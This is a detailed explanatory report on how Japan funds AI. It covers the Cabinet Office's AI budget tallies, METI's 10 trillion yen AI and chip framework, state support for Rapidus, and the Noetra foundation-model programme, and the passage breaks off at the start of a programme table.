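# How Japan's government funds AI: the budgets behind the AI Strategy Headquarters and the AI Basic Plan

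## How the AI budget is decided and counted, and how large it is

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the law came fully into force that September. It provides for a national AI Basic Plan and an AI Strategy Headquarters, which is chaired by the prime minister and includes every cabinet minister. The cabinet adopted the first plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December 2025. The second, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), followed on 14 July 2026. The government intends to keep revising the plan about once a year because the technology changes so quickly. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries for the prime minister, also keeps the official count of AI spending.

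### The Headquarters has no budget to hand out

Under the second plan's last chapter, the Headquarters tracks ministries' progress in carrying out the plan, sets benchmarks and coordinates where needed. The chapter doesn't give it the power to approve, cut or hold a budget. Both plans name the ministries responsible for each measure and, where there are several, mark which one leads. Those ministries have to request the money themselves.

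The Headquarters does have political weight, because its members are the same people who adopt the government's draft budget. At its meeting on 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi issued seven instructions. The first was that more than 100,000 officials should be able to use the government's in-house AI system from May 2026, as quoted in the Digital Agency's slide deck on the system, *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026). An instruction like this puts pressure on a ministry to find the money but doesn't provide any funding.

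Administering AI policy costs very little. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, *令和９年度 予算概算要求の概要* (2026), the Cabinet Office asked for 449 million yen, up from 91 million, to run the government's panel of AI experts, carry out surveys under the Act, advise businesses, review the law and host an AI summit. The request also contains one large new item, 100.9 billion yen for "vertical AI", meaning systems built for a particular field. The money would pay for work on problems that several fields share, and for common foundations such as safety evaluation and data links. If this item survives the autumn negotiations, the centre of government will have much more AI money to direct, though a separate body, the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, steers the budget line it belongs to.

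### From request to budget

Ministries send their budget requests to the Finance Ministry at the end of August for the fiscal year that starts the following April. They negotiate through the autumn, the cabinet adopts a draft budget in December, and parliament normally passes the initial budget by the end of March. A ministry can also request funding for a programme without stating an amount (*jikō yōkyū*) and settle the figure in the negotiations.

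The government can add a supplementary budget during the year. Article 29 of the Public Finance Act restricts these budgets to cases such as a shortfall in spending that the state legally owes, or costs that have become especially urgent because of events after the government drew up the original budget. In practice, the government adds one every year. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, in *来年度予算の基本方針原案、補正頼みから当初予算中心へ* (2026), reported that supplementary budgets supplied 15.0 trillion yen of policy spending in fiscal 2024 and 18.3 trillion in fiscal 2025. In its budget policy for fiscal 2026, the cabinet conceded that supplementary budgets had become routine and had grown, but it still had ministries prepare the fiscal 2026 budget and the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget as one package.

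An AI programme that looks small in the initial budget may have received most of its money a few months earlier, in the supplementary budget. AI funding is therefore best judged by taking each late-autumn supplementary budget together with the initial budget that follows it.

### The tally

At each of these stages, once the ministries' budgets are drawn up, the Cabinet Office goes through them and adds up the AI items. No single body controls the money in the total.

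| Stage | AI-related budget (billion yen) |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 supplementary | 165.3 |
| Fiscal 2025 initial | 196.9 |
| Fiscal 2026 request (August 2025) | 188.9 plus unpriced requests |
| Fiscal 2025 supplementary | 438.0 |
| Fiscal 2026 initial | 502.7 |

The figures come from four one-page Cabinet Office summaries: *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）* for the fiscal 2025 initial budget, *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について* for the fiscal 2026 request, *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）* for both supplementary budgets, and *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* for the fiscal 2026 initial budget. The fiscal 2024 initial budget included 117.6 billion yen for AI.

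The first pair of supplementary and initial budgets totals 362.2 billion yen, and the second totals 940.7 billion yen, 2.6 times as much.

In August 2025 ministries' AI budget requests added up to slightly less than they already had, because the largest item was left out of the sum. A few months later the total was more than two and a half times the request. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which spends most of Japan's AI and chip money, had requested support for AI and semiconductors without stating an amount, so the Cabinet Office could list the item but not add it to the total. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications did the same with a plan to help spread data centres around the country. METI had also made an unpriced request for fiscal 2025, so a low August figure does not indicate that the government is losing interest.

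In August, METI requested 2,044.4 billion yen for fiscal 2026, excluding AI and chips, for which it gave no amount. In the December draft, METI (2025) put AI and chips at 1,239.0 billion, nearly four times the previous year's 332.8 billion, and its total budget at 3,069.3 billion. Without AI and chips, the total was 1,830.3 billion, about a tenth less than METI had requested, so the Finance Ministry trimmed the ministry's other programmes.

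Only part of that 1,239.0 billion yen counts as AI in the Cabinet Office's tally. The easily identifiable part is a single METI programme of 387.3 billion yen to develop AI models for robots and other machines, which makes up 77% of the fiscal 2026 tally. The rest of the tally, across all ministries, comes to 115.4 billion yen, less than the entire tally for fiscal 2025. Most of METI's remaining money goes to chips under the government's 10 trillion yen framework for AI and semiconductors, and is not counted.

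### The four headings

The Cabinet Office sorts the two most recent budgets by the four policies of the Basic Plan.

| Heading (billion yen) | Fiscal 2025 supplementary | Fiscal 2026 initial |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 50.2 | 43.8 |
| Create AI | 360.5 | 455.9 |
| Make AI trustworthy | 24.0 | 1.1 |
| Work with AI | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Total | 438.0 | 502.7 |

"Create AI", which covers models, research, computing power and networks, accounts for 82% of the first budget and 91% of the second. "Use AI" covers adoption in government, farming, care, construction and defence, and "work with AI" is mostly training and education. Both budgets need to be counted because nearly all the money for trustworthiness was in the supplementary budget, while the initial budget had only 1.1 billion yen for it.

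The headings are hard to follow further back because the categories changed. For the fiscal 2025 initial budget, the Cabinet Office used three older categories and put 178.0 billion of the 196.9 billion yen under the first, which combined innovation in AI with innovation through AI. For the fiscal 2026 request, it used another set and left 24.7 billion yen unclassified because officials could not decide where it belonged. The overall totals are a better guide to growth over time than any one heading.

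### What the count takes in and leaves out

The tally rests on a few rules that the Cabinet Office prints in small type, and they push the total in different directions.

Where officials cannot separate the AI share of a larger programme, they leave the programme out of the total. The summaries still list many such programmes as "part of" (*uchisū*) a larger sum. One example in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget is METI's help for small firms that adopt digital tools and AI, which is part of 340 billion yen. If a tenth of the 340 billion yen went on AI, that would equal two thirds of everything counted under "use AI". Job training that includes AI skills is another example. The tally therefore probably understates what the state spends on getting people and companies to use AI, as opposed to building it.

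The Cabinet Office may still count some money for a "part of" entry, however. Under "create AI" in the same supplementary budget, the programmes listed with specific amounts add up to about 189 billion yen, but the heading total is 360.5 billion. The other 171 billion or so must come from unpublished shares of larger programmes that officials calculated, or from items missing from the summary, so outsiders cannot reproduce the total from the published entries.

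The Cabinet Office also counts top-ups to multi-year funds. Each fund receives a lump sum in one budget and pays it out over several years, but the Cabinet Office counts the whole sum in the year of the top-up. A large top-up can therefore look like a surge in spending followed by a cut, even if the money reaches researchers and companies at a steady pace. The totals record what parliament authorised in a given budget and are a poor guide to actual spending that year.

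Each programme goes only under the heading that fits it best. This avoids double counting, but the published list can still mislead. In the supplementary budget, a Cabinet Office allocation of 34.1 billion yen appears under three of the four headings. It pays for trials of generative AI at regional banks and for shipbuilding robots ("use AI"), for a study of a test site for robots and a way to assess the safety of self-driving cars ("create AI"), and for strengthening the Japan AI Safety Institute ("make AI trustworthy"). Each entry gives the amount as "part of 34.1 billion". The one-heading rule evidently applies to the individual projects rather than to the whole allocation. Counting the full amount each time would give 102.3 billion yen, three times the real sum, and the list does not show what each project costs.

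The count includes some spending that is only loosely related to AI. The clearest example is a Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications scheme to make digital infrastructure more resilient by spreading undersea cables and similar facilities across the regions. AI services need cables, as does all other internet use. Going by the order of the list, the scheme accounts for 40.0 billion yen, or 9% of the supplementary tally, and the Cabinet Office classifies it under "create AI".

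Actual AI spending could therefore be higher or lower than the tally. The jump between the two pairs of budgets is much too large to be due to undersea cables, and METI's model programme alone accounts for two thirds of it. Smaller changes, such as 10 or 20 billion yen under one heading, could easily result from how officials classified an item.

### The fiscal 2027 requests

Ministries filed their latest requests in August 2026 under new rules. On 30 July, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *経済財政諮問会議* (2026), Takaichi created a "strong and prosperous Japan" investment category, separate from ordinary spending, for programmes that should raise the economy's long-run growth. Ministries could request as much as they needed under it, with or without stating an amount. She said there was no longer anything that deserved to be called a ceiling on requests. She also told ministries to put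 permanent programmes in the initial budget so that the government could stop relying on supplementary budgets.

The requests came to 143.1 trillion yen, of which 12.2 trillion was in the new category. The total is 17% higher than the initial fiscal 2026 budget of 122.31 trillion yen (Xinhua, *Japan's FY2027 budget requests hit record 915 bln USD*, 2026), but part of the increase is spending that would previously have gone into a supplementary budget. Compared with the fiscal 2025 budget including supplementary spending, which was 133.5 trillion yen, the increase is about 7%.

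News agencies reported two different totals for METI's fiscal 2027 budget request. Jiji Press, in *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* (2026), reported on 20 August that METI would ask for 7.7268 trillion yen, about two and a half times its previous budget. Two weeks later Xinhua, reporting on the Finance Ministry's figures, put the request at 5.70 trillion yen. Both reports put 4.53 trillion yen in the new investment category, so the difference of about 2 trillion yen is in the rest of the request.

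The figures probably differ because they cover different accounts. The Finance Ministry's 143.1 trillion yen is for the general account, the state's main budget. METI adds its special accounts, which are separate books for purposes such as energy and patents. The fiscal 2026 budget had a similar gap of 2.2 trillion yen. *令和８年度 経済産業省関係予算のポイント（概要）*, a summary of METI's spending, lists 869.4 billion yen for the general account, while METI's own total for that year was 3,069.3 billion. METI's request of 7.73 trillion yen is comparable with its earlier totals, while the 5.70 trillion figure is comparable with the national 143.1 trillion.

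Neither figure is specific to AI. Within the 4.53 trillion yen, Jiji Press listed 1,434.2 billion for semiconductor production, AI that operates robots, and other purposes, and about 680 billion for critical minerals. The 1,434.2 billion combines AI with chips, so it is not comparable to the Cabinet Office's 502.7 billion.

A much larger figure comes from a government roadmap published in June 2026, in which combined public and private investment in 17 strategic fields is expected to exceed 370 trillion yen by 2040 (News On Japan, *Takaichi Government Targets 370 Trillion Yen Investment Push*). AI and chips account for 101.6 trillion yen of this, according to Yu (2026) in *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion*. The cabinet included the 370 trillion yen in its economic policy of 21 July, but parliament has not voted on it as a budget. *Ministry seeks unprecedented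 US$49bil budget* (The Star, 2026) links the size of METI's request to both the roadmap and the new budget rules. The government also plans to produce a detailed programme by the end of 2026, setting out five years of public and private investment and, where possible, the scale of state support after the first year.

### Where things stood in early December 2026

Fiscal 2026 has had one supplementary budget so far. Parliament enacted the 3.11 trillion yen budget on 5 June to soften the rise in energy prices during the conflict in the Middle East, according to Japan Herald's *Japan parliament enacts 3.11 trln yen extra budget for FY 2026*. Of that total, 2.5 trillion yen was a reserve solely for that purpose.

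On 24 November Takaichi ordered a second supplementary budget. Three days later Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said it would be limited to disaster response and other things that had become truly necessary since the budget, but she gave no size or date (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *片山財務相、2次補正は「災害対応など真に必要なもの」に限定*, 2026). No AI items have appeared. If she keeps to that rule there should be few, because most of the previous year's 438.0 billion yen was for things that are hard to describe as emergencies, such as research programmes, computing facilities and retraining.

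The rule may not hold. The draft budget policy of 24 November has ministries move recurring programmes to the initial budget, but according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun it sets no numerical limit on supplementary budgets and still allows them for reasons as loose as smoothing out the timing of projects. The Finance Ministry's advisory council on fiscal policy welcomed the change but warned that merely relabelling supplementary spending as initial spending would not be real reform. Borrowing costs also put pressure on the total. They were at three-decade highs when the requests came in, AsiaOne reported in *Japan budget requests swell to pandemic-era scale under Takaichi* (2026).

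The cabinet expects to adopt the fiscal 2027 draft budget by the end of December, and the Cabinet Office has not yet published a tally of AI items in the fiscal 2027 requests. If ministries have moved items from the supplementary budget into those requests, it would be fairer to compare the tally with the 940.7 billion yen in the last initial and supplementary budgets combined than with the 502.7 billion yen in the initial budget alone. A fiscal 2027 total of 800 billion yen, for example, would then be a cut.

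## The 10 trillion yen framework for AI and semiconductors

The 1,239.0 billion yen that METI received for AI and chips in fiscal 2026 is part of a seven-year commitment. On 22 November 2024 the cabinet adopted the AI and Semiconductor Industrial Base Strengthening Framework as part of an economic package. Under the framework, the government promises more than 10 trillion yen of public support through fiscal 2030, which it hopes will lead to more than 50 trillion yen of public and private investment over ten years. Companies and their lenders would have to supply roughly 40 trillion yen of that total.

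METI's summary of the bill that followed in February 2025 divides the 10 trillion yen into about 6 trillion of grants and research commissions and more than 4 trillion of financial support, such as buying shares and guaranteeing debts. The state does not get grant money back, but shares may gain or lose value, and a guarantee costs nothing unless the borrower defaults. The 10 trillion yen is therefore closer to the amount the state is willing to risk than to the amount it will ultimately spend.

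### What the 2025 law changed

The law gave new powers to the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under METI. According to METI's outline of the law, IPA can now buy shares in a chip maker, guarantee its bonds and bank loans, and give it subordinated loans, which the company repays only after its other debts. It can also guarantee borrowing by companies that install large AI servers. The METI minister approves IPA's rules for these investments after consulting the finance minister.

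METI picks the chip maker through an open call. The minister designates a type of very fast chip that Japan cannot reliably produce, invites plans, and selects the applicant best able to carry one out. On 21 November 2025, METI selected Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips in Chitose, Hokkaido.

The law also created a new government bond, which can be issued only from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2030 and within a limit that parliament sets each year. The Public Finance Act normally restricts borrowing to public works, investments and loans, so the law makes an exception. The money passes through a new chip and AI account inside the special account for energy. The legal reason is that better chips and wider use of AI should help keep energy supply and demand stable. METI argued similarly in October 2024 that generative AI would need low power consumption to be competitive. This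 argument fits efficient chips, but the law also covers factories, raw materials and AI models, where the link to energy is looser.

### How much the government has budgeted

METI published a running total on 3 April 2026. By then the framework had received money in four budgets.

| Budget | Total (billion yen) | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 supplementary | 1,463.0 | "Post-5G" research 991.6; chip factories 471.4 |
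| Fiscal 2025 initial | 332.8 | "Post-5G" research 161.7; shares in Rapidus 100.0; shared design and production facilities 31.8; chips for AI on devices 29.5; energy-saving chips 9.8 |
| Fiscal 2025 supplementary | 252.5 | "Post-5G" research 153.7; shared facilities 98.8 |
| Fiscal 2026 initial | 1,239.0 | "Post-5G" research 673.8; AI models for robots and machines 387.3; shares in Rapidus 150.0; energy-saving chips 6.7 |
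| Total | 3,287.3 | |

METI's table misprints the fiscal 2025 figure for energy-saving chips as 29.8 billion yen. The correct figure, given in METI's companion document, is 9.8 billion yen. With the misprint, the items add up to 20 billion yen more than the subtotal.

The fiscal 2026 items also fall about 20 billion yen short of their total, but for a different reason. METI's items add up to the account's net spending, which excludes transfers between government accounts. The Finance Ministry put net spending at 1,218.8 billion yen and gross spending at 1,239.0 billion. The difference is probably the cost of servicing the new bonds.

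METI set up the Post-5G programme to develop communications systems beyond 5G, but it has become the main channel for funding advanced chip research, including the work at Rapidus, and has also paid for some AI models. It accounts for 60% of the money budgeted under the framework.

The government has now budgeted about a third of the 10 trillion yen. Only 250 billion yen of that has gone to buying shares. Nearly all the rest, about 3 trillion yen, is for grants and commissions, which is already half of the 6 trillion yen planned for them, with four fiscal years to go. Unless the later years rely far more on shares, loans and guarantees, grants and commissions will exceed the plan.

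### Where the fiscal 2026 money comes from

The chip and AI account's three main sources of money in fiscal 2026 are new chip and AI bonds (787.2 billion yen), the energy account (394.0 billion) and the state's investment account (57.8 billion). The initial budget for fiscal 2025 contained no new bonds, so the new borrowing more than covers the account's entire increase.

The government has to repay the chip and AI bonds by fiscal 2050 with transfers from the investment account, which holds state stakes in companies and gets most of its income from dividends. Its expected income for fiscal 2026 is 558.5 billion yen, including 350.8 billion in dividends, which is not enough to repay even that year's bonds at once. Repaying them over 24 years would cost about 33 billion yen a year before interest, which looks manageable. But if the government issued the same amount every year until fiscal 2030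 and repaid it over the following twenty years, repayments would be nearly 200 billion yen a year, more than half of the current dividends. The investment account also has to fund other things, such as capital for the Japan Bank for International Cooperation.

Of the 394.0 billion yen from the energy account, 387.3 billion comes from Green Transformation (GX) bonds, which the state issues to pay for cutting emissions, and 6.7 billion from the petroleum and coal tax, according to METI's energy agency. The government will repay the bonds through carbon pricing, which charges companies for their emissions. The 2023 law that created the bonds also introduced carbon pricing, and a 2025 amendment put emissions trading into law, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *GXをとりまく国内外の動向と今後の対応の方向性について* (2025).

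Officials call both types "bridging" bonds, because the state borrows now against a specific source of future revenue. The Ministry of Finance's *「8.3兆円」の内訳* puts the state's income from them in fiscal 2026 at 1.8 trillion yen, made up of 1.0 trillion from GX bonds and 0.8 trillion from chip and AI bonds.

### Climate bonds for an AI model

The 387.3 billion yen for AI models that can operate robots and machines comes entirely from GX bonds. The programme accounts for 37% of the GX bonds in the fiscal 2026 budget. It receives more than METI's programmes for next-generation nuclear reactors, flexible solar cells, and cleaner steel and chemical production combined.

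The government's reason is that the models will be energy-efficient and that industry can use them to cut emissions. METI cites the first AI Basic Plan, which calls for energy-efficient models as a contribution to the green transformation. The Cabinet Secretariat brought AI to its GX expert group on 18 December 2025, five days before the cabinet adopted that plan. The experts had little time to scrutinise a programme of this size. According to the minutes, they had two hours to discuss AI, three other fields, the progress of the whole GX budget and changes to the investment strategy.

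METI has also set no target for the model programme's emissions or power use. According to its description, the programme will have performance targets based on leading international benchmarks, which officials will revise each year. It is about 130 times as large as METI's 3 billion yen programme for energy-saving AI chips, for which the ministry does have energy and emissions forecasts. METI expects the chip programme to improve performance per unit of power at least fivefold, and to cut carbon dioxide by about 13.7 million tonnes by fiscal 2032. These forecasts are uncertain, but outsiders can check them.

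Yamazaki (2026), of the think tank Climate Integrate, which analyses the GX budget every year, complained that it is hard to see climate and energy spending as a whole. Her colleague Mizota (2026) pointed out that the government plans to issue 20 trillion yen of GX bonds over ten years, but that annual issuance has fallen from 1.6 trillion to 1 trillion yen while the gap between planned projects and bonds issued has widened. Spending over a third of a shrinking annual amount on AI makes both problems worse. The case for this spending depends on energy savings that METI has not yet quantified.

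### Rapidus

Rapidus is by far the framework's largest recipient. It plans to start mass-producing 2-nanometre chips, the most advanced generation now in production, in fiscal 2027.

| State support for Rapidus | Billion yen |
|---|---|
| Research commissions up to fiscal 2025 | about 1,700 |
| Research commissions, fiscal 2026 | about 630 |
| Research commissions planned for fiscal 2027 | about 300 |
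| Shares bought in fiscal 2025 | 100 |
| Shares planned for fiscal 2026 | 150 |
| Total | about 2,880 |

Some of the first 1,700 billion yen predates the framework. In fiscal 2026, Rapidus accounts for about 780 billion yen, or 63%, of the framework's 1,239.0 billion yen. Rapidus and the AI model programme together account for 94%.

The state pays a larger share of the costs at Rapidus than at other chip makers. It pays up to half the cost of most new factories, whereas under a research commission it pays for the work itself. A national research agency that owns equipment for making the chips can also give it to IPA for free, and IPA can then contribute it to the company in exchange for shares.

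In February 2026, IPA invested 100 billion yen in Rapidus, and 32 other investors, mostly companies, put in 167.6 billion. The government had expected 130 billion from private investors and took the higher figure as a sign of confidence. The private investment is only a sixth of the 1 trillion yen that Rapidus hopes to raise from private shareholders. The company also wants more than 2 trillion yen in private loans, partly with state guarantees, and those guarantees alone could use up much of the framework's 4 trillion yen for financial support.

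IPA supplied 37% of that February investment but received only 11.5% of the votes, because many of its shares are non-voting. Prime Minister Takaichi said the government had kept its share of the votes low so that Rapidus could make decisions quickly as a private company. Once IPA invests the next 150 billion yen, the state will have provided about 60% of the capital. Rapidus's finance chief said private shareholders would still hold more than 80% of the votes in normal times.

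The state can intervene through IPA, which holds a golden share that lets it veto important decisions that threaten economic security or the aims of chip policy. IPA can also convert its non-voting shares into voting ones, which would give it more than two thirds of the votes. Under rules that METI published in February, conversion requires a serious problem, such as likely insolvency, fraud or the long-term incapacity of top managers, that talks with the company have failed to fix. The arrangement protects Rapidus from political meddling, but the state's shares may be worth very little by the time it can take control.

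The biggest commercial uncertainty is demand. Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, said in February that the company was in talks with more than 60 potential customers, mostly foreign firms interested in chips for AI and high-performance computing, and that some might make announcements in the second half of 2026. He also said Rapidus was still at an early stage, comparing its progress to reaching the first of ten stations on a mountain climb.

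Rapidus's competitors are already producing. Taiwan's TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025, and its existing plants were reportedly fully booked for 2026. This could help Rapidus, since customers who can't get capacity in Taiwan need another supplier. But METI's market review also lists reports of three more TSMC plants and a possible Samsung expansion in Texas, so the shortage may have eased by the time Rapidus can produce in volume.

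Parliament enacted the fiscal 2026 budget on 7 April, after which METI planned to decide on the year's support for Rapidus. In May, JEITA's *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2026年版* (2026) reported that the Chitose site had started up smoothly and made a prototype 2-nanometre chip. JEITA represents the electronics industry, which benefits from the subsidies, and a prototype is a long way from making chips reliably and at a profit. The June investment roadmap aims for 80 trillion yen in chips and AI for machines, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The government also plans to manage the fields most important to economic security in special accounts, as it already does with chips.

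### Yearly reviews

METI set up a subcommittee in December 2024 to monitor the whole framework, including progress towards the 50 trillion yen target. In May 2025, it also tightened the rules for individual projects under two chip funds. METI now has to consult outside experts before it approves support, and again each year when the company reports on its progress. The experts check milestones such as finishing a production line or making the first shipment, and the reviews continue until the company's obligation to keep producing ends. Companies also have to revise their plans when markets or international conditions change.

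The "Post-5G" programme, which pays for Rapidus's research, already had a stricter system. Outside experts review progress every year before the next instalment goes out, so METI can in principle stop paying. For fiscal 2026 METI also budgeted 980 million yen for specialists to examine the business, legal and financial aspects of supporting next-generation chip production, and to advise on how the state should use its rights as a shareholder.

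These checks are useful, but the experts consulted under the two chip funds work under confidentiality, which limits what parliament and the public can learn from them. Stopping payments after a bad review would also be politically hard, because METI Minister Ryosei Akazawa has called Rapidus a national project that must succeed in the national interest.

### The dispute over cost and risk

Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of the lower house, challenged the spending in the Budget Committee in February 2025. He calculated from METI's data that the state had put 5.8 trillion yen into chip funds in seven years, including the fiscal 2025 budget then before parliament (Tatsumi, 2025, *半導体基金に国費投入 7年間で5.8兆円 さらに10兆円規模で支援*). The funds still held 3.38 trillion yen in fiscal 2023. He listed maximum grants of 1,208 billion yen for TSMC and 920 billion yen for Rapidus. He also asked whether Rapidus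 would get more, and it has since received much more.

His total includes roughly 1.7 trillion yen from the framework's first two budgets, so it overlaps with the framework. The large balance shows that the government kept adding money well before companies had used the money already in the funds. It does not prove waste, because factories take years to build and the funds pay out as work progresses.

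The government defends the spending mainly by arguing that Japan has little choice. Japanese companies once had about half of the world chip market and now have less than 10%. In October 2024 METI argued that other countries were spending heavily to attract the industry, and that if Japan reduced its support, the gains from a growing market would go abroad. It also pointed to new investment, jobs and higher wages around the factories.

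That argument is stronger for TSMC than for Rapidus. TSMC is an established manufacturer with customers, and the state is paying for part of a plant in Kumamoto. Rapidus has never mass-produced a chip, and the state is paying for most of its development. The benefits of regional investment would also be much smaller if the factory failed to find buyers. METI acknowledges several of the risks in its draft roadmap, including a shortage of chip designers, weak demand from Japanese industry and the rising cost of new plants.

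The working group that advises the government on the AI and chip roadmap includes Koike, the president of Rapidus, and executives from Fujitsu, Sony and Tokyo Electron. Their expertise is useful, but some of them have a direct interest in how much the state spends.

### Why the framework and the AI tally can't be added together

The framework and the Cabinet Office's AI tally count some of the same money. In fiscal 2026, both include at least the 387.3 billion yen for AI models and the 3 billion yen for energy-saving AI chips listed in the Cabinet Office and METI's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026). Adding the tally's 502.7 billion yen to the framework's 1,239.0 billion gives 1,741.7 billion, but counting the shared items only once reduces the total to at most 1,351.4 billion.

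The money for Rapidus is counted in the framework but not in the AI budget tally. A broader definition of AI spending could reasonably include it, because Rapidus expects AI to be one of the main uses for its chips. Whether to include it affects comparisons with other countries' AI budgets more than almost any other choice, because the Rapidus money for fiscal 2026, about 780 billion yen, is larger than the whole tally.

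The overlap is harder to measure in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, where the 153.7 billion yen "Post-5G" programme is only a "part of" entry. The programme probably accounts for most of the roughly 171 billion yen under "create AI" that outsiders cannot trace. The only other "part of" entry under that heading is worth at most 34.1 billion yen, so if the list is complete, the tally must include at least 137 billion yen of the "Post-5G" money.

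## Money for domestic models, compute and government use of AI

METI's 387.3 billion yen programme to develop an AI model for robots and other machines is the largest item in the fiscal 2026 AI tally and is due to run for five years. One company, Noetra, won the contract to build the model.

### What METI is paying for

The programme funds a multimodal foundation model, a large general-purpose model that handles text, images, video and sound and that other developers can adapt. METI wants it as a base for "physical AI", meaning robots, self-regulating factories and self-driving vehicles. The funding agency NEDO, which manages the programme for METI, set two deadlines in its basic plan, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*. By March 2029 the model should reason about text, images, video and sound, and produce artificial training data for companies' own models. By March 2031 it should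 also understand physical properties and real spaces.

METI's evaluation plan, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), sets a less ambitious goal for the first model, which is to match the basic performance of the free, downloadable open models that Japanese companies already use. Those models keep improving, so the standard will rise during development.

METI gives the money to NEDO, which commissions the research rather than subsidising part of the cost. NEDO's two main reasons are that a private Japanese company would struggle to afford enough graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, on its own, and that it is unclear whether a general-purpose Japanese model would have a market, because that depends on outside factors such as foreign export controls. If good foreign models remain available, a Japanese one may have few paying customers.

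METI plans quarterly check-ins and a fuller review every six months, at which outside experts decide whether to approve the next budget request or release the next payment. It had not set the performance benchmarks when it published the evaluation plan in April. The plan does include some numerical targets:

- at least one new model a year, with its weights (the learned numbers that others need to run and adapt it)
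- 30 papers at major conferences in fiscal 2026
- use of the model by at least 80% of the domestic companies working on physical AI by fiscal 2030

The 80% target is easier to meet than it looks, because it covers only companies that receive certain kinds of state support and counts training on the model's artificial data as use. METI could meet it by requiring companies that receive other subsidies to use the model, even if they preferred a foreign one.

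The programme's evaluation plan has a goal of helping to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 60 million tonnes in 2035, though METI's budget sheet for the programme has no emissions target. To get that figure, METI took International Energy Agency estimates of what AI could save in industry, transport and buildings, and applied them to Japan's emissions. The estimate therefore covers AI use across the economy and doesn't show how much this model would contribute.

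### Noetra

SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda led the founding of the company, each taking a stake of more than 10%, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI* (2026). That report appeared on 12 April, during NEDO's call for proposals, which ran from 24 March to 22 April (NEDO, 2026). Rival groups had four weeks to bid, although the programme had been public since the December draft budget.

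METI announced on 30 June that it had selected Noetra, which would receive about 390 billion yen in fiscal 2026, according to TechNews' *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (2026). The company had 44 investors by its launch in July. Preferred Networks (2026), a Tokyo AI developer, is an investor and a participant in the project.

The project has two parts, according to NEDO's summary of the winning proposal, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*. Noetra builds and supplies the models, while the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research body, leads more exploratory work on theory and model design. AIST's partners are among 13 research institutions that include Oxford and Cambridge, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). Noetra has to start releasing model weights within Japan during the project, which matters to companies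 outside the consortium because their taxes help fund the model.

Press reports put total state support at about 1 trillion yen over five years, which DIGITIMES describes as a plan and 台灣產經新聞網 as a maximum. Parliament has approved only the first year's money, which is 39% of that total. If the total stays at 1 trillion yen, the other four years will average about 153 billion yen each, and the AI tally could drop sharply in fiscal 2027 unless other programmes grow.

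No separate fiscal 2027 request for the model has appeared, only METI's combined figure for AI and chips.

Much of the money will go on computing power. Noetra is starting with AI servers run by Japanese providers and plans its own site with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). Construction is due to begin in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. 台灣產經新聞網 reported that the site will be in Sakai, near Osaka. On that schedule, the chips, which were Nvidia's latest in 2026, will be about two years old when the site opens, and Noetra will have only nine months to use them before the March 2029 deadline.

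Noetra had not released a model when it launched in July. It plans to start with a model for language and reasoning in fiscal 2026, due by the end of March 2027 under METI's target of one model a year. A model that also handles images, video and sound should follow by fiscal 2028. DIGITIMES reported that the planned model would be larger than any existing Japanese one, the largest of which has around 700 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), though size alone is a poor guide to how useful it will be in a factory.

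### GENIAC, the earlier scheme

Until 2026, METI mainly supported AI developers through the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC), which NEDO has run since February 2024 with money from the Post-5G research programme. GENIAC helps developers pay for computing time, usually their largest cost in training a model, and brings them together to share what they learn.

GENIAC spreads its bets much more widely than the new programme. NEDO's list of foundation-model projects under the Post-5G programme includes:

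- an openly available Japanese language model of about the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020
- a multimodal model for fully self-driving cars
- speech models that work in real time
- specialised models for anime, drug development and food retailing

The scheme has since moved closer to industry and now pays for field-specific models, models that control robots, and preparing manufacturing data for AI training. It also offers prizes for applications that help with social problems. In February 2026 METI and NEDO held a briefing for developers of robot models.

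NEDO also supports work on the robots themselves. *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発* describes a project by the company Atom to build a two-legged robot with five-fingered hands and a model to control it. By September 2029, Atom aims to have 200 robots and 150,000 hours of usable data. It wants the robots to complete 90% of tasks in familiar conditions and 75% in new surroundings. These targets are much more specific than METI's for Noetra, though Atom will test its robots on its own benchmark.

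METI's main target for the whole Post-5G programme is for at least half the technologies it funds to reach practical use. That rate doesn't measure how good GENIAC's models are. GENIAC may have helped many companies learn to build and adapt models, but NEDO says in its case for the Noetra project that Japanese developers of specialised models still rely on foreign models as their base.

### Why the rest of the initial budget shrank

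Excluding the Noetra programme, the AI total in the initial budget fell by 81.5 billion yen between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. The Cabinet Office's lists for the fiscal 2025 initial budget, the supplementary budget and the fiscal 2026 initial budget suggest that most of this fall reflected when funding was budgeted.

| Programme (billion yen) | Fiscal 2025 initial | Fiscal 2025 supplementary | Fiscal 2026 initial |
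|---|---|---|---|
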